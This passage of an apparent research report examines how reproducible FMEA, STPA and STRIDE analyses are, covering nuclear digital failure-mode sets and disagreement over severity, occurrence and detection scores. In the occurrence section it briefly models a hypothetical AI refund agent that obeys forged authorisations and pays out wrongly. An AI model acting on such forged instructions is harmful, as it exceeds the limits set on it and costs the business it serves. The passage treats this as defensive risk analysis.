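The order in which analysts do the work can change what they find. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two threat analysis techniques in industry, one that considers risk at the start and one that considers it at the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. Those who considered it last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. The two techniques did not differ in productivity, so the longer work may partly explain the additional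 high-priority threats. Even so, two competent teams that do the same work in a different order could produce systematically different lists.

Assumptions have a similar effect. The STRIDE teams could add their own if they wrote them down, and two did. One assumed unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. The other assumed that the system shared its data storage with other systems, which added threats of information disclosure. Both assumptions were reasonable and changed the correct answer. Because the teams had written them down, the researchers could allow for them when marking the reports. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) point out that analysts in practice often leave their assumptions implicit. A reader who then finds a threat on only one of two lists cannot tell whether the other team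 overlooked it or had a reason to leave it out.

The researchers asked for one example of each kind of threat, which largely removed differences in the STRIDE lists caused by the level of detail. If the teams had listed every threat separately for every element of their diagrams, the average team would have had 214 applicable threats instead of about 60, and that total would have depended heavily on how many data flows the team drew. A software FMEA could use a similar rule, for instance by entering "message arrives late" once for all connections of the same type. The drawback is that a late message may be harmless on one connection and dangerous on another.

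It remains unclear whether teams reproduce each other's results better than individuals do. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports an experiment on Net-HARMS, a method for finding risks across a whole work system. The researchers compared participants' analyses with one prepared by two experts. Individual analyses matched it poorly, but the match improved significantly when the researchers pooled them. This experiment measured validity, not reproducibility, and the researchers combined the lists afterwards instead of having participants work together. A group that discusses each entry may find ideas that no member would have had alone, or it may settle early on whatever its most senior member mentions. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare several groups with several sets of individuals on the same system.

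### STPA, fixed prompts and FMEA

Some engineers think FMEA itself is the problem and that a different method would suit software better. The main candidate is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for unsafe control actions instead of failures of parts. They identify the accidents they want to prevent, diagram what controls what, list the commands that could be hazardous, and ask how each could come about. For a train door, analysts using FMEA would ask how the door sensor could fail, while those using STPA would ask when an "open" command would be dangerous, for instance while the train is moving. They might find that the controller could send that command with no part broken, by correctly following an incomplete specification.

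In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson claims that STPA can handle very complex systems and can reveal early in development "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only in operation. Even if true, this would not make STPA more reproducible, since two teams could each find more problems than before and still find different ones. A shared control diagram might make two teams' findings more similar, but the hospital groups' lists of failures were not similar even though their process maps were.

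*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The participants were 21 engineering and computing students, most of them at master's level and with little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven on the control software of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group derived from its analysis, rather than failure modes.

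| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of all types of requirement | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The differences between the methods in the number of requirements were statistically significant, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most thorough of the three but the slowest. The extra time may explain much of STPA's lead over FMEA. The STPA groups' share of the requirements was 36% larger than the FMEA groups', but they worked 23% longer, so their share per minute was only about 10% larger. The gap in the types of requirement was also small.

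Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first of these shares "recall", but they calculated it from what the groups reported, not from an independent list of what the groups should have found. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, but the total would have been higher if two groups had reported the same requirement and both had received credit for it. So either no two groups reported the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates as separate entries. The figures therefore show which method produced the longest lists, but not how much the lists overlapped.

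The types of requirement are more informative because their shares add up to well over 100%, so on average the FMEA and STPA groups must have had at least a third of the types in common. But these types are broad categories such as "missing input" or "wrong output", and two groups can easily have different entries in the same category.

Since only one group used each method on each system, the experiment could not test whether two STPA groups agree better than two FMEA groups. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared the results participants got when they applied STPA, Net-HARMS or EAST-BL on two occasions. All three methods had weak to moderate repeatability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them, though STPA identified the most risks. The study did not include FMEA or measure agreement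 between analysts, but analysts who can't closely reproduce their own STPA results are unlikely to reproduce a colleague's much better.

Fixed prompts, often called guide words, are a less drastic remedy. The military checklist of typical failure conditions is an early example. STRIDE takes the idea further than most methods by combining six categories with a detailed catalogue. The catalogue gave the student teams nearly all the correct answers in general form, so they had only to decide which ones applied, but they still left out most of them. Scandariato and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without a catalogue, so it may still have helped. The result does show that giving every team the same long list of prompts is not enough to make the lists they produce alike.

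Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students compared their individual requirements before each group agreed on a common list. Keeping the individual lists would give researchers nine sets of seven analyses, each set applying one method to one system, and let them directly compare agreement under STPA and FMEA. Projects outside the laboratory offer similar opportunities. For *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, hospital teams in Singapore and London each carried out an FMEA of home dialysis independently, then adjusted the results together. Two teams that analyse the same software this way could measure their overlap with little extra effort if they save both lists before merging them.

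## How failure modes are chosen for software and digital systems

An electrical relay, a switch that a small current opens or closes, has very few ways to fail. It can stick open or closed, and the manufacturer can often say how frequently each happens. Two engineers who analyse the same relay will probably write down the same failure modes. A program has no such short list of failure modes, so its analysts must first choose what to count as one. Some of the most detailed work on this choice comes from nuclear power, because plants have been replacing relays and analogue circuits with digital systems, and regulators have had to decide what they can learn from an FMEA of those systems.

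### Why a program has no short list of failure modes

*Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance* (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011; NUREG/IA-0254), a joint American and French study, starts from the reasons each kind of device fails. A relay fails because it wears out, and the effects travel along wires shown on the circuit diagram. A program fails when a particular combination of inputs and internal states triggers a defect that was there all along. Because a program does not wear out, it would have given the same wrong answer on its first day under the same conditions.

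Suppose a small program keeps a tank of water at a set temperature. Once a second, it subtracts the measured temperature from the target, multiplies the difference by a fixed gain, adds the result to a stored power setting, and sends the new setting to the heater. This works well for two years. Then an electrician cuts the heater's supply for an hour but leaves the program running. The water cools, and the power setting climbs far beyond what the heater can deliver. When the supply returns, the heater stays at full power long after the water reaches its target, because the setting takes so long to come down. The fault, present from the start, is that the power setting has no upper limit. The failure is the overheating, which the power cut triggered.

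A fault is a state, which can last for years, and a failure is an event. *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2014), a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) known as RIL-1002, distinguishes strictly between the two. Three of the experts the NRC consulted thought it meaningless or misleading to say that software fails at all, because software never loses an ability it once had. The NRC therefore prefers to say that software has fault modes and the system running it has failure modes. It found that the technical literature uses "failure modes" for faults, fault modes and their effects. The regulators' own usage also shifted, and RIL-1002 gives the name "failure modes" to four items that Betancourt and colleagues had called the fault modes of a software module.

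Betancourt and colleagues illustrate how many faults a program could contain with a system that shuts down a reactor when conditions become unsafe. Such a system typically reads more than 50 sensors, each with more than 100 possible values, so there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of readings. For each combination, a program could be wrong for that combination alone. A computer checking ten billion combinations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ seconds to check them all. Faults can also depend on earlier readings, which makes the number of possible faults unlimited.

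This calculation shows that nobody can list every fault, but it does not rule out a complete list of failure modes. If we ignore timing, every one of these faulty programs either shuts down a healthy reactor or leaves an unsafe one running. Analysts could easily agree on those two failure modes, but knowing them would not help anyone find the fault. Choosing failure modes for software therefore means compromising between a short list that most people can reproduce and a detailed one that helps a programmer find the fault.

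Analysts could instead sort faults by the human mistake behind them. Betancourt and colleagues suggest four kinds: a missing or incorrect requirement, a wrongly translated requirement, an addition that nobody specified, and a faulty bought-in component. They doubt that this helps, because the categories do not describe behaviour. An analyst can trace the effects of a relay that is "stuck open" through the circuit, but an addition that nobody specified could have any effect.

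### How the level of analysis changes the list

Suppose two analysts examine the heater program before anyone has cut the power. One divides it into functions and the other into variables. Each works through every part with a fixed set of prompts.

| | Analysis by function | Analysis by variable |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Read the temperature; calculate the power; send the power to the heater | Temperature, target, error, gain, power |
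| Ways each part can go wrong | No result, wrong result, late result | Too high, too low |
| Entries | 9 | 10 |
| Entries with a counterpart on the other list | 2 | 8 |
| Entries without one | 7 | 2 |

On the function list, "reads the wrong temperature" corresponds to two entries on the variable list, and "calculates the wrong power" corresponds to six. The variable list has nothing about missing or late results, or about a correct figure that arrives garbled at the heater. The function list has nothing about a wrong target, because none of the three functions sets the target. If each entry can match only one other, the lists share 2 of 17 distinct entries, a Jaccard index of 12%. If one entry can match several, the index is 2/11, or 18%. Both are below the 20% for the two hospital groups, although neither analyst has overlooked anything at the chosen level.

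Both lists also cover the missing limit, one with "calculates the wrong power" and the other with "power too high". Neither entry mentions a power cut, so either analyst could complete the row without noticing the fault.

Published methods differ in the same way. NRC found six distinct versions of software FMEA, all of which engineers had adapted from hardware methods:

- Goddard, of the car-parts maker TRW Automotive, treats each software element as a black box early in the design, then examines every variable and algorithm once a detailed design exists.
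- Bowles and Wan analyse functions, interfaces and variables separately. They demonstrated this on a program that keeps a ball suspended at a set height in a tube.
- Lutz and Woodhouse work from the requirements, with one table for faults in data and another for faults in events, such as a command that arrives in the wrong order.
- Hecht and colleagues examine each operation in an object-oriented design model, partly by computer.
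- Ozarin works from the code and asks what would happen if a variable took an unintended value.
- Snooke and colleagues automate the analysis of code by turning it into a model through which faults can spread.

Two teams could both report doing a software FMEA but have examined quite different things. Agreeing to analyse software function by function would not fully solve this, because different analysts can divide the same program into different functions, as Hecht and colleagues point out. Analysing one output variable at a time leaves less room for judgement, but it misses programming mistakes that affect several variables at once.

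The labour required also influences the choice. Betancourt and colleagues report Goddard's estimate that if the analysis of a whole system takes six weeks of labour, the detailed version will probably take six or seven months. Ozarin still prefers to work from the code, because he thinks the analysis becomes less accurate as it moves up from individual operations to whole packages. At the higher levels, analysts rely more on what the software should do and less on what it actually does.

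### Eleven lists of digital failure modes

In 2008 an advisory committee told NRC's commissioners that engineers did not understand the failure modes of digital systems well. The commissioners asked their staff to report on progress in identifying these failure modes, and this request led to RIL-1002. In 2010 the staff consulted 22 experts from universities, industry and public bodies such as NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, through interviews and a two-day meeting. This did not produce a set of failure modes that the staff could use to judge whether a system was safe. They then reviewed more than 150 documents and spoke to five more specialists.

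NRC ended up with eleven sets of failure modes, which it labelled A to K. It used Set A, from the collaboration with the French institute IRSN, as the reference because this was the most informative set available when the work began. Set A has four failure modes for a software module:

- timing: it performs its function too early, too late or never;
- value: it produces the wrong value;
- unwanted function: it does something that it should not do;
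- interference: it disrupts another module.

The staff then tried to match each failure mode in the other ten sets to one or more of these four. The counts of their matches follow.

| Set | Origin | Failure modes | Match one reference mode | Match several | Match none | Reference modes with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Advisory committee to NRC | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Interference |
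| C | Automotive control software | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Interference |
| D | Car brakes, steering and throttle | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Timing |
| E | Databases of instrument failures | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Timing, interference |
| F | NASA records of anomalies and failures | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
| G | FMEA of software architecture | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Value, unwanted function, interference |
| H | Paper on systematic design | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Timing, value, unwanted function |
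| I | Reliability models of digital controls | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | All four |
| J | International group of nuclear risk analysts | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | None |
| K | Electric power industry research | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Total | | 57 | 32 | 9 | 16 | |

Of the 57 failure modes, 41 (72%) matched at least one of the four reference modes in Set A, but these are so broad that a match is weak evidence of agreement. Only three of the ten sets cover all four reference modes, and five have no failure mode that matches interference. NRC considers interference more common in networked systems and in complex systems that rely on software, and warns that controlled tests may not reveal it. An analyst who takes prompts from one of those five sets would not be reminded to look for interference.

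These figures show how much an analyst's starting point can depend on which published set of failure modes they have. They do not measure reproducibility directly, because the sets come from different industries and serve different purposes, and nobody applied all eleven to one system.

NRC also matched entries inconsistently. It counted "no function" in Set K as a timing failure but "failure to actuate" in Set J as a wrong value, although both describe a system that does nothing when it should act. It matched "high output" in Set E to a wrong value but left "signal fails high" in Set I unmatched. It also treated a crashed task as a timing failure in the text and as a wrong value in the table. Shebl faced similar decisions when she compared the hospital groups' long worksheets, but NRC had trouble with such decisions even with entries of a few words and a reference set of four.

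From the eleven sets, NRC put together a single one, Set L, with nine failure modes:

- no output on demand;
- output without demand;
- incorrect output value;
- output at the wrong time;
- output that lasts too long or not long enough;
- intermittent output;
- output that flutters, or fluctuates rapidly;
- interference with another system;
- Byzantine behaviour, in which one part of a distributed system behaves arbitrarily and disrupts the rest.

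NRC accepts that the fifth to eighth entries in the list could count as special cases of the first four, but kept them separate because their consequences or the way to recover from them may differ. This overlap can lead analysts to record the same failure differently. For the overheated tank, one analyst could reasonably enter that the power was too high, and another that the heater stayed on for too long.

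NRC concluded that a particular system may have failure modes that are not in Set L, and may lack some or all of those in the set. It also concluded that the set may not be suitable for determining how safe a system is. A regulator would need a complete list of failure modes to be sure that an FMEA had not missed a critical condition, and several experts doubted that anyone could write such a list for a moderately complex system. Michael Holloway of NASA told the staff that "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". A digital system can also do something undesirable without any failure. The power industry's own research, which produced Set K, began after plants saw unexpected behaviour from digital systems that had already been through extensive FMEAs.

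NRC still thought Set L could help engineers design a system or work out why its performance has deteriorated, but it decided not to look for more failure modes itself.

### Whether regulators should ask for a software FMEA

NRC found no sound technical basis for requiring or endorsing any of the six methods in licence applications, so none of them led it to change its rules. There was no standard procedure, some methods worked only with certain programming languages or kinds of system, and the effects of an imagined fault could vary with the time and situation.

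Betancourt and colleagues had already argued that software FMEA adds little to a regulator's assurance. Strict development and testing should leave few faults in a reactor's safety software, and those faults are unknown, because the developers would otherwise have corrected them. Analysts therefore have to search an enormous number of possible faults for the few that exist, and FMEA is poorly suited to tracing their effects. A late result from one module may be harmless or catastrophic, depending on when other modules need it. A module can also overwrite a value belonging to another module that has no visible connection to it, and months may pass before anything goes wrong.

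Four incidents illustrate the argument, including the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and a breakdown of AT&T's telephone network in 1990. The most relevant took place at Palo Verde, an American nuclear plant, where engineers discovered a fault in the reactor's core protection calculator in May 2005. The system requirements stated that if the redundant input cards in one channel failed, the calculator should recognise this and trip the channel, which counts as a call to shut down the reactor. Because this requirement was mistranslated during a software update, the new software instead kept using the last good reading. If conditions had become dangerous after the cards failed, the channel could have continued to treat those conditions as normal. A shared cause that disabled the sensors of several channels could have prevented all of them from detecting the danger.

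The mistake was in the software's specification, which the program followed correctly. An analyst might well have entered "both input cards fail" and looked up how the software would respond. If the analyst relied on the specification, they could have recorded the use of the last good reading as a safeguard and moved on to the next row. Betancourt and colleagues conclude that FMEA could not have identified the fault, because the method does not involve checking the source code against what the plant needs and gives no reason to suspect this fault over any other.

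Betancourt and colleagues probably claim too much here. An analyst who also had the original system requirements would have had a good chance of noticing the contradiction. NASA's guidance on software FMEA lists inconsistencies between requirements and design among the problems the method can identify. The objection about source code also does not apply to Ozarin's method or Snooke's, which both start from the code. Betancourt and colleagues judged the four incidents in hindsight, without asking anyone to analyse the original software. The Palo Verde case is better evidence that the result of an FMEA depends on which documents the analyst reads.

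Engineers who have used software FMEA during development are more positive about it. Lutz and Woodhouse applied it to 24 software modules on two spacecraft and found it feasible and useful for checking requirements, although it was tedious and depended on accurate documentation and the analyst's knowledge. Goddard told the NRC staff that its purpose is to show that the system will detect a problem and handle it safely, whatever the cause, and that it cannot verify the quality of the software. This aim is more modest and achievable than finding every fault, because one safeguard can deal with many different faults. For example, an upper limit on the heater's power figure would guard against a high value whether it came from a long power cut or a wrong gain.

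One success reported for software FMEA may have come from a different method. The Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute found a defect in a small, critical piece of reactor protection software that testing and formal verification (mathematical checking against a specification) had both missed. NRC attributed the discovery to software FMEA, but Betancourt and colleagues had attributed it to fault tree analysis three years earlier. Their account is more convincing because it describes the steps the institute took. The institute first identified the most serious hazard, a reactor that does not shut down on demand, then worked backwards through the program's logic to find what could cause it.

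### Rules and standard lists

NASA asks analysts to set their ground rules before they start, as the 1980 military standard does, and adds that no rules are right or wrong as long as everyone knows them in advance. Under its sample rules, analysts leave out failures caused by human error, ignore electrical wiring, and enter identical items only once if their failures have identical effects. Another sample rule treats the failure of two components at once as credible if the hazard is catastrophic, but not if it is merely critical. A team following that rule could have left out the double failure at Palo Verde if it had rated the hazard as critical rather than catastrophic.

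Ground rules don't help if the analysts disagree about what a failure mode is. NASA gives gamma radiation, power fluctuations and "cat hair in hard drive" as examples of failure modes, although all three are causes. It also lists operator mistakes, which its sample rule on human error would exclude. Rules also can't make up for differences in knowledge. NASA acknowledges that the method depends on what the analyst knows, and advises including reviewers from different backgrounds and writing down every assumption so that the reviewers can challenge it.

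*Developing Rules for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of Computer Software* (2003), an SAE paper, seems to be the most direct attempt to make software FMEA reproducible. It proposes rules for analysing software at any stage of its design. The rules are meant to give consistent results across analysts without needless complexity. A rule that fixed the level of analysis would have removed much of the disagreement over the heater. But without experiments comparing separate analysts, it is unclear how much such rules help.

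Analysts can also use a shared list of failure modes. DIGREL, a task group under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, set out to create one for those who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear plants. Set J in RIL-1002 comes from DIGREL's interim work, with examples from ten organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. NRC thought Set J's seven failure modes described only four distinct effects: no signal on demand, a late response, an unwanted response, and harm to other functions. It thought "failure to actuate" and "loss of function", for example, added nothing to "no actuation signal when demanded". Even so, NRC considered Set J more useful than its own reference set for diagnosing what had gone wrong.

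In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) reviewed existing failure mode taxonomies, including the Nuclear Energy Agency's, and found that the nuclear industry still has no agreed list, although some categories recur. For a software task, these are a crash, a hang, a late response, an incorrect response and no response. All five were among the six failure modes that NRC's advisory committee proposed in 2008. The terms for software failures thus seem fairly stable, at least within this industry.

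Applying that vocabulary to real events still takes judgement. Liu and colleagues searched American plants' reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023 for terms such as "software" and "microprocessor". They found 206 candidates, read them, and judged that 43 concerned digital control systems. They acknowledge that the classification of borderline cases depends on the reviewer, and they give no figure for agreement between reviewers.

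They also examined a broader industry database for 1997 to 2023 and identified 636 events that potentially involved digital control systems. Software played a part in 178 of these, but the cause was unknown in 109 (61%) of those. Records like these can help analysts check a standard list of the ways digital systems misbehave, but they are much less useful for compiling a list of the underlying faults.

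## Agreement on severity, likelihood and detection scores

A standard list of failure modes, like those the nuclear industry has worked on, determines which failures analysts consider, but they still have to score each one. The two hospital groups gave very different scores even to the 17 failures they had both identified. Researchers can study disagreement over scores separately by giving all analysts the same list.

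### Three scales and their product

Szamosi and Pokorádi's *The Intersubjective Knowledge of Effect for FMEA Analysis* takes its definitions of the three 1-to-10 scales from a car industry manual. Severity measures a failure's effect on the customer, from unnoticeable to dangerous. If a failure has several effects, analysts score the worst. Occurrence measures how often a particular cause produces the failure. For detection, analysts assume that the failure has happened and judge how likely it is to get past the existing checks. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000.

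Adding a point to one score raises the RPN by the product of the other two. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detection has an RPN of 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. One more point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A one-point disagreement about severity therefore changes the RPN most for failures that are frequent and hard to detect.

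Small differences on all three scales also compound. The refund agent's row had scores of 6, 5 and 7, which give an RPN of 210. An analyst who scored everything one point higher would get 336, and one who scored everything one point lower would get 120. According to Szamosi and Pokorádi, car makers used to act on any RPN above 125, and engineers still have this limit in mind although the industry has dropped it. Under that rule, a company would fix the failure if its analyst got 336 but not if its analyst got 120.

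### Objections to multiplying the scores

The usual mathematical objection to multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. Multiplying them only makes sense if, for example, an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. A model occurrence scale in *Uma abordagem para FMEA baseada em métodos quantitativos*, a Brazilian doctoral thesis (Dalosto, 2018), is far from proportional. A score of 1 stands for one failure in a million, 2 for one in 20,000, 4 for one in 1,000, 5 for one in 400 and 10 for one in 2. Going from 2 to 4 or from 5 to 10 doubles the RPN, but the failure is 20 times as frequent in the first case and 200 times as frequent in the second.

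*Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (Banghart, 2016) summarises further objections that Bowles raised in 2003. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, so 88% of the range is empty, with the largest gaps above 600. Very different failures can share an RPN, which implies the three scores matter equally. Reducing risk to a single number also encourages managers to set arbitrary thresholds.

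According to Szamosi and Pokorádi, one of the car industry's own manuals also warned that a dangerous failure scored 10 × 2 × 2 gets a lower RPN (40) than a milder one scored 4 × 5 × 3 (60). A German manual suggested alternatives to the RPN, including the product or the sum of severity and occurrence. Adding scores is easier to defend than multiplying them when each step on a scale stands for a several-fold increase, as most steps on Dalosto's occurrence scale do.

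The current automotive handbook replaced the RPN with action priority tables, which assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of the three scores. The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Because each priority level covers many combinations, a one-point difference in a score often changes nothing, but at a boundary it can move a failure up or down a level. The tables avoid the RPN's arithmetic problems, but analysts can still disagree because they have to choose the same three scores.

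### What happens when everyone scores the same list

Szamosi and Pokorádi gave six groups of three people the same ballpoint pen, list of 15 possible failures and written instructions. All the participants were training in quality assurance and had similar qualifications. The groups' average RPNs ranged from 16 to 173. Three groups averaged above the old limit of 125, and the other three averaged 43 or less.

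The groups differed most on occurrence, where their averages ranged from 1.3 to 7.1, compared with 4.5 to 8.3 for severity. This may be because it was easier to describe a severe failure in the instructions than to specify how often pens break. Two groups had almost the same average RPN, 170 and 173, but one thought the failures were frequent and the other thought they were harder to detect. Szamosi and Pokorádi attribute the differences to each group's attitude to risk. They report only averages, so the groups may have ranked the 15 failures similarly even though some groups gave much higher scores than others.

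Banghart asked fifteen aerospace practitioners, each with at least a year's experience of FMEA, to rate the severity of given failure modes of a fighter jet in four classes, from I (death or loss of the aircraft) to IV (negligible). The participants worked alone in three trials, held in random order at least a week apart, with three failure modes in each. In one trial they had only a description of the system, in another they also had irrelevant failure and accident data, and in the third they had data that Banghart describes as relevant. After he excluded incomplete answers, 117 ratings remained.

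| Information given | System | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Flight controls | 20 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Irrelevant data added | Landing gear | 15 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Relevant data added | Hydraulics | 10 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

Each row of the table combines three failure modes, so a wide spread does not prove that people disagreed. If everyone had put one failure mode in class I, another in class II and the third in class III, the row would be evenly spread despite perfect agreement. But for any division of the counts among the failure modes, at least 23 of the 117 ratings (20%) must have differed from the most common rating for the same failure mode, and the true figure is probably higher.

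Banghart concludes that any data made participants less cautious and that they could not tell relevant data from irrelevant data, but the evidence is weak. The share of class I ratings fell from 56% with no data to 36% with irrelevant data and 26% with relevant data, but only the difference between no data and relevant data was statistically significant. Each trial also used a different system, so the hydraulic failures may have been less dangerous. It is also unclear whether the relevant data were relevant, because Banghart generated the failure records at random and, in describing that trial, calls them irrelevant and refers to landing gear accidents.

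Banghart's result on experience is similarly limited. Participants with ten or more years of FMEA experience chose class I in 12 of 27 ratings, and the others chose it in 33 of 90, but the difference is not significant. The experienced group had only four participants, as he acknowledges. The comparison also tests whether experienced people are more cautious, not whether they agree more with each other.

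### Measuring people like instruments

Dalosto's thesis, from the Federal University of Itajubá, adapts the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, which factories use to check measuring instruments. In such a study, several people measure the same parts several times, which shows how much of the variation comes from the people and the instrument rather than the parts. Dalosto treated the FMEA as the instrument and the failure modes as the parts. He analysed four cases and then tried his own method in a fifth, at a logistics company.

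He reports how often all the raters gave identical scores, a figure he labels "ICC" although it is not the intraclass correlation. He also calculates Kendall's W, which measures how similarly the raters ranked the items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The table leaves out his second case, which covers the same yacht failures as the first.

| Case | Raters | Failure modes | Severity: identical (W) | Occurrence: identical (W) | Detection: identical (W) | RPN: identical (W) |
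|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht design | 6 | 18 | 1 (0.70) | 2 (0.53) | 9 (0.21) | 0 (0.67) |
| Plasma coating in a factory | 3 | 5 | 0 (0.74) | 0 (0.15) | 0 (0.12) | 0 (0.16) |
| Hospital emergency department | 5 | 21 | 0 (0.33) | 2 (0.42) | 0 (0.28) | 1 (0.29) |
| Dispatch at a logistics company, Dalosto's method | 5 | 21 | 12 (0.96) | 15 (0.98) | 14 (0.98) | 7 (0.99) |

In the first three cases, raters seldom gave identical scores, but they often agreed to some extent on which failures were more severe. They agreed less on detection, where none of the three values of W differed significantly from chance. The yacht designers' agreement on detection was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.04. They all gave the same detection score to half the failures, but they used only the scores 3 and 4, mostly 3, so many of their scores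 would match by chance.

Differences between raters can become large when their scores are multiplied. In the hospital case, the five raters' RPNs for one failure were 4, 6, 336, 648 and 810. All five RPNs matched for only one failure, and even then one rater had scored it 5 × 6 × 6 and the others 6 × 6 × 5.

The plasma coating case is the only one with repeated ratings. A quality analyst, a process engineer and an industrial engineer scored the same five failure modes three times, two to three weeks apart. The process engineer gave the same severity all three times for four of the five failures, and the other two did so for only one. Nobody gave any failure the same detection score three times. The quality analyst's RPNs for one failure were 56, 288 and 20. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between analysts may come from inconsistency in each analyst's own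 scoring rather than from settled differences of opinion.

### What "occurrence" means for software and AI

A factory can count how often a seal leaks, but for a software fault, analysts have to estimate how often the trigger arises. For the missing limit in the heater program, that means estimating how often somebody cuts the heater's supply for long enough while the program keeps running.

Suppose this happens once every two years. The rate per year is then 1 in 2, which scores 10 on Dalosto's scale. But the program recalculates the power every second, so the rate per calculation is about 1 in 63 million, which scores 1. Two analysts who agree on all the facts could therefore arrive at RPNs that differ by a factor of ten. The scale allows this because it lists ratios without specifying a unit, such as years or calculations.

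In practice the analysts would not know about the fault, so when they score "power too high" during design, they have to combine the probability that the program contains such a fault with the frequency of its trigger. One analyst may give a low score because she trusts the programmers, and another a high one because he has seen many power cuts, but the scores alone don't show these reasons.

For an AI model, occurrence also depends on who uses it. Suppose the refund agent obeys one in 20 forged authorisations, and one customer in 1,000 sends one. It then pays out wrongly for one customer in 20,000, which scores 2 and gives the row an RPN of 6 × 2 × 7 = 84. If the trick spreads online and one customer in 20 tries it, the rate rises to one in 400, the score to 5 and the RPN to 210, with no change to the model. Repeated attempts raise the rate further, because a customer who tries 20 times,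 with an independent one-in-20 chance each time, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

It would help to split the likelihood score into two figures, one for how often the triggering situation arises and one for how often the system fails when it does. Developers can measure the failure rate by testing the model, but the frequency of the situation is a forecast about users and needs revising when their behaviour changes. With separate figures, two analysts could see that they agree closely about the model but disagree about how often users will encounter the situation.

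### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Banghart wrote in 2016 that many changes to FMEA had been proposed but that he had found no study that tested one empirically. Dalosto's logistics case is a partial exception. Five people discussed the failure modes of the company's dispatch process until everyone understood them. They then agreed on scales anchored to performance, maintenance, cost and frequency, displayed the scales in the meeting room and scored 21 failures individually. Dalosto's method also includes telling raters beforehand that their agreement will be measured, which he expects to make them more careful.

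The five raters agreed far better than the raters in his other cases, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.76 and 0.85 for the three scores. This is encouraging, but no comparison group scored the same failures without the preparation, so the failures may simply have been easier to score. It is also unclear whether the anchors helped more than the discussion, in which raters may have picked up each other's opinions. The most important limitation is that the five raters wrote their scales together. A separate team might have written different anchors and agreed just as well on different scores.

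Consensus meetings have the same weakness. They remove disagreement within a team, but the hospital groups settled their scores by consensus and still differed from each other. Banghart also cites a study by Ashley and Armitage, who found that the severity ratings a group agreed on differed from the average of its members' ratings. He recommends collecting individual scores before the team discusses them, which at least preserves a record of how much people disagreed.

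Fuzzy scoring replaces a single score with a range, so that an 8 becomes "between 7 and 9, most likely 8". Szamosi and Pokorádi suggest it to reduce differences between groups, but Dalosto's second case gives little support for this. When he applied a fuzzy method to the yacht designers' scores, W for the RPN fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The exact figure is doubtful because his tables for this case do not match. But nearly all the fuzzy scores are direct translations of the designers' original ones, and converting scores to ranges does not reduce the disagreement between designers.

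In pairwise comparison, analysts decide which of two failures is worse instead of giving each a number. None of these studies tried it. It might work for severity, since the yacht designers and the factory staff agreed fairly well on the order of severity but rarely chose identical scores. It looks less promising for detection, where raters did not agree on the order either. The method is also laborious, because 50 failures make 1,225 pairs.

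Raters agree poorly on detection, which is a reason to leave it out, as the researchers at the Indonesian ministry did. For an AI system, however, leaving it out could hide the difference between a wrong refund that staff notice the same day and one that nobody ever notices.

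## Failure taxonomies for AI systems and how consistently people apply them

An analyst can score a wrong refund only after entering it in the worksheet, and what analysts enter depends on how they divide the system. The two analysts of the heater program shared few entries because one analyzed it by function and the other by variable. AI systems leave at least as much room for such differences. Researchers have proposed taxonomies (fixed sets of named categories) to organize AI failures, and a few have measured how consistently people apply them.

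### Two ways to divide the refund agent

Suppose the shop has extended its refund agent so that it retrieves the refund policy from a document store, and staff must approve large refunds. One analyst divides the system into four components: the language model, the retrieved documents, the payment tool and the human approval. Another follows a claim through four steps: look-up, decision, approval and payment. Each analyst lists eight failure modes.

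| By component | By workflow step |
|---|---|
| Documents: the store returns an outdated policy | Look-up: the agent works from an outdated policy |
| Payment tool: pays the wrong amount | Payment: the customer receives the wrong amount |
| Payment tool: pays twice after a timeout | Payment: the customer receives two refunds |
| Human approval: nobody answers the request | Approval: the claim waits past its deadline |
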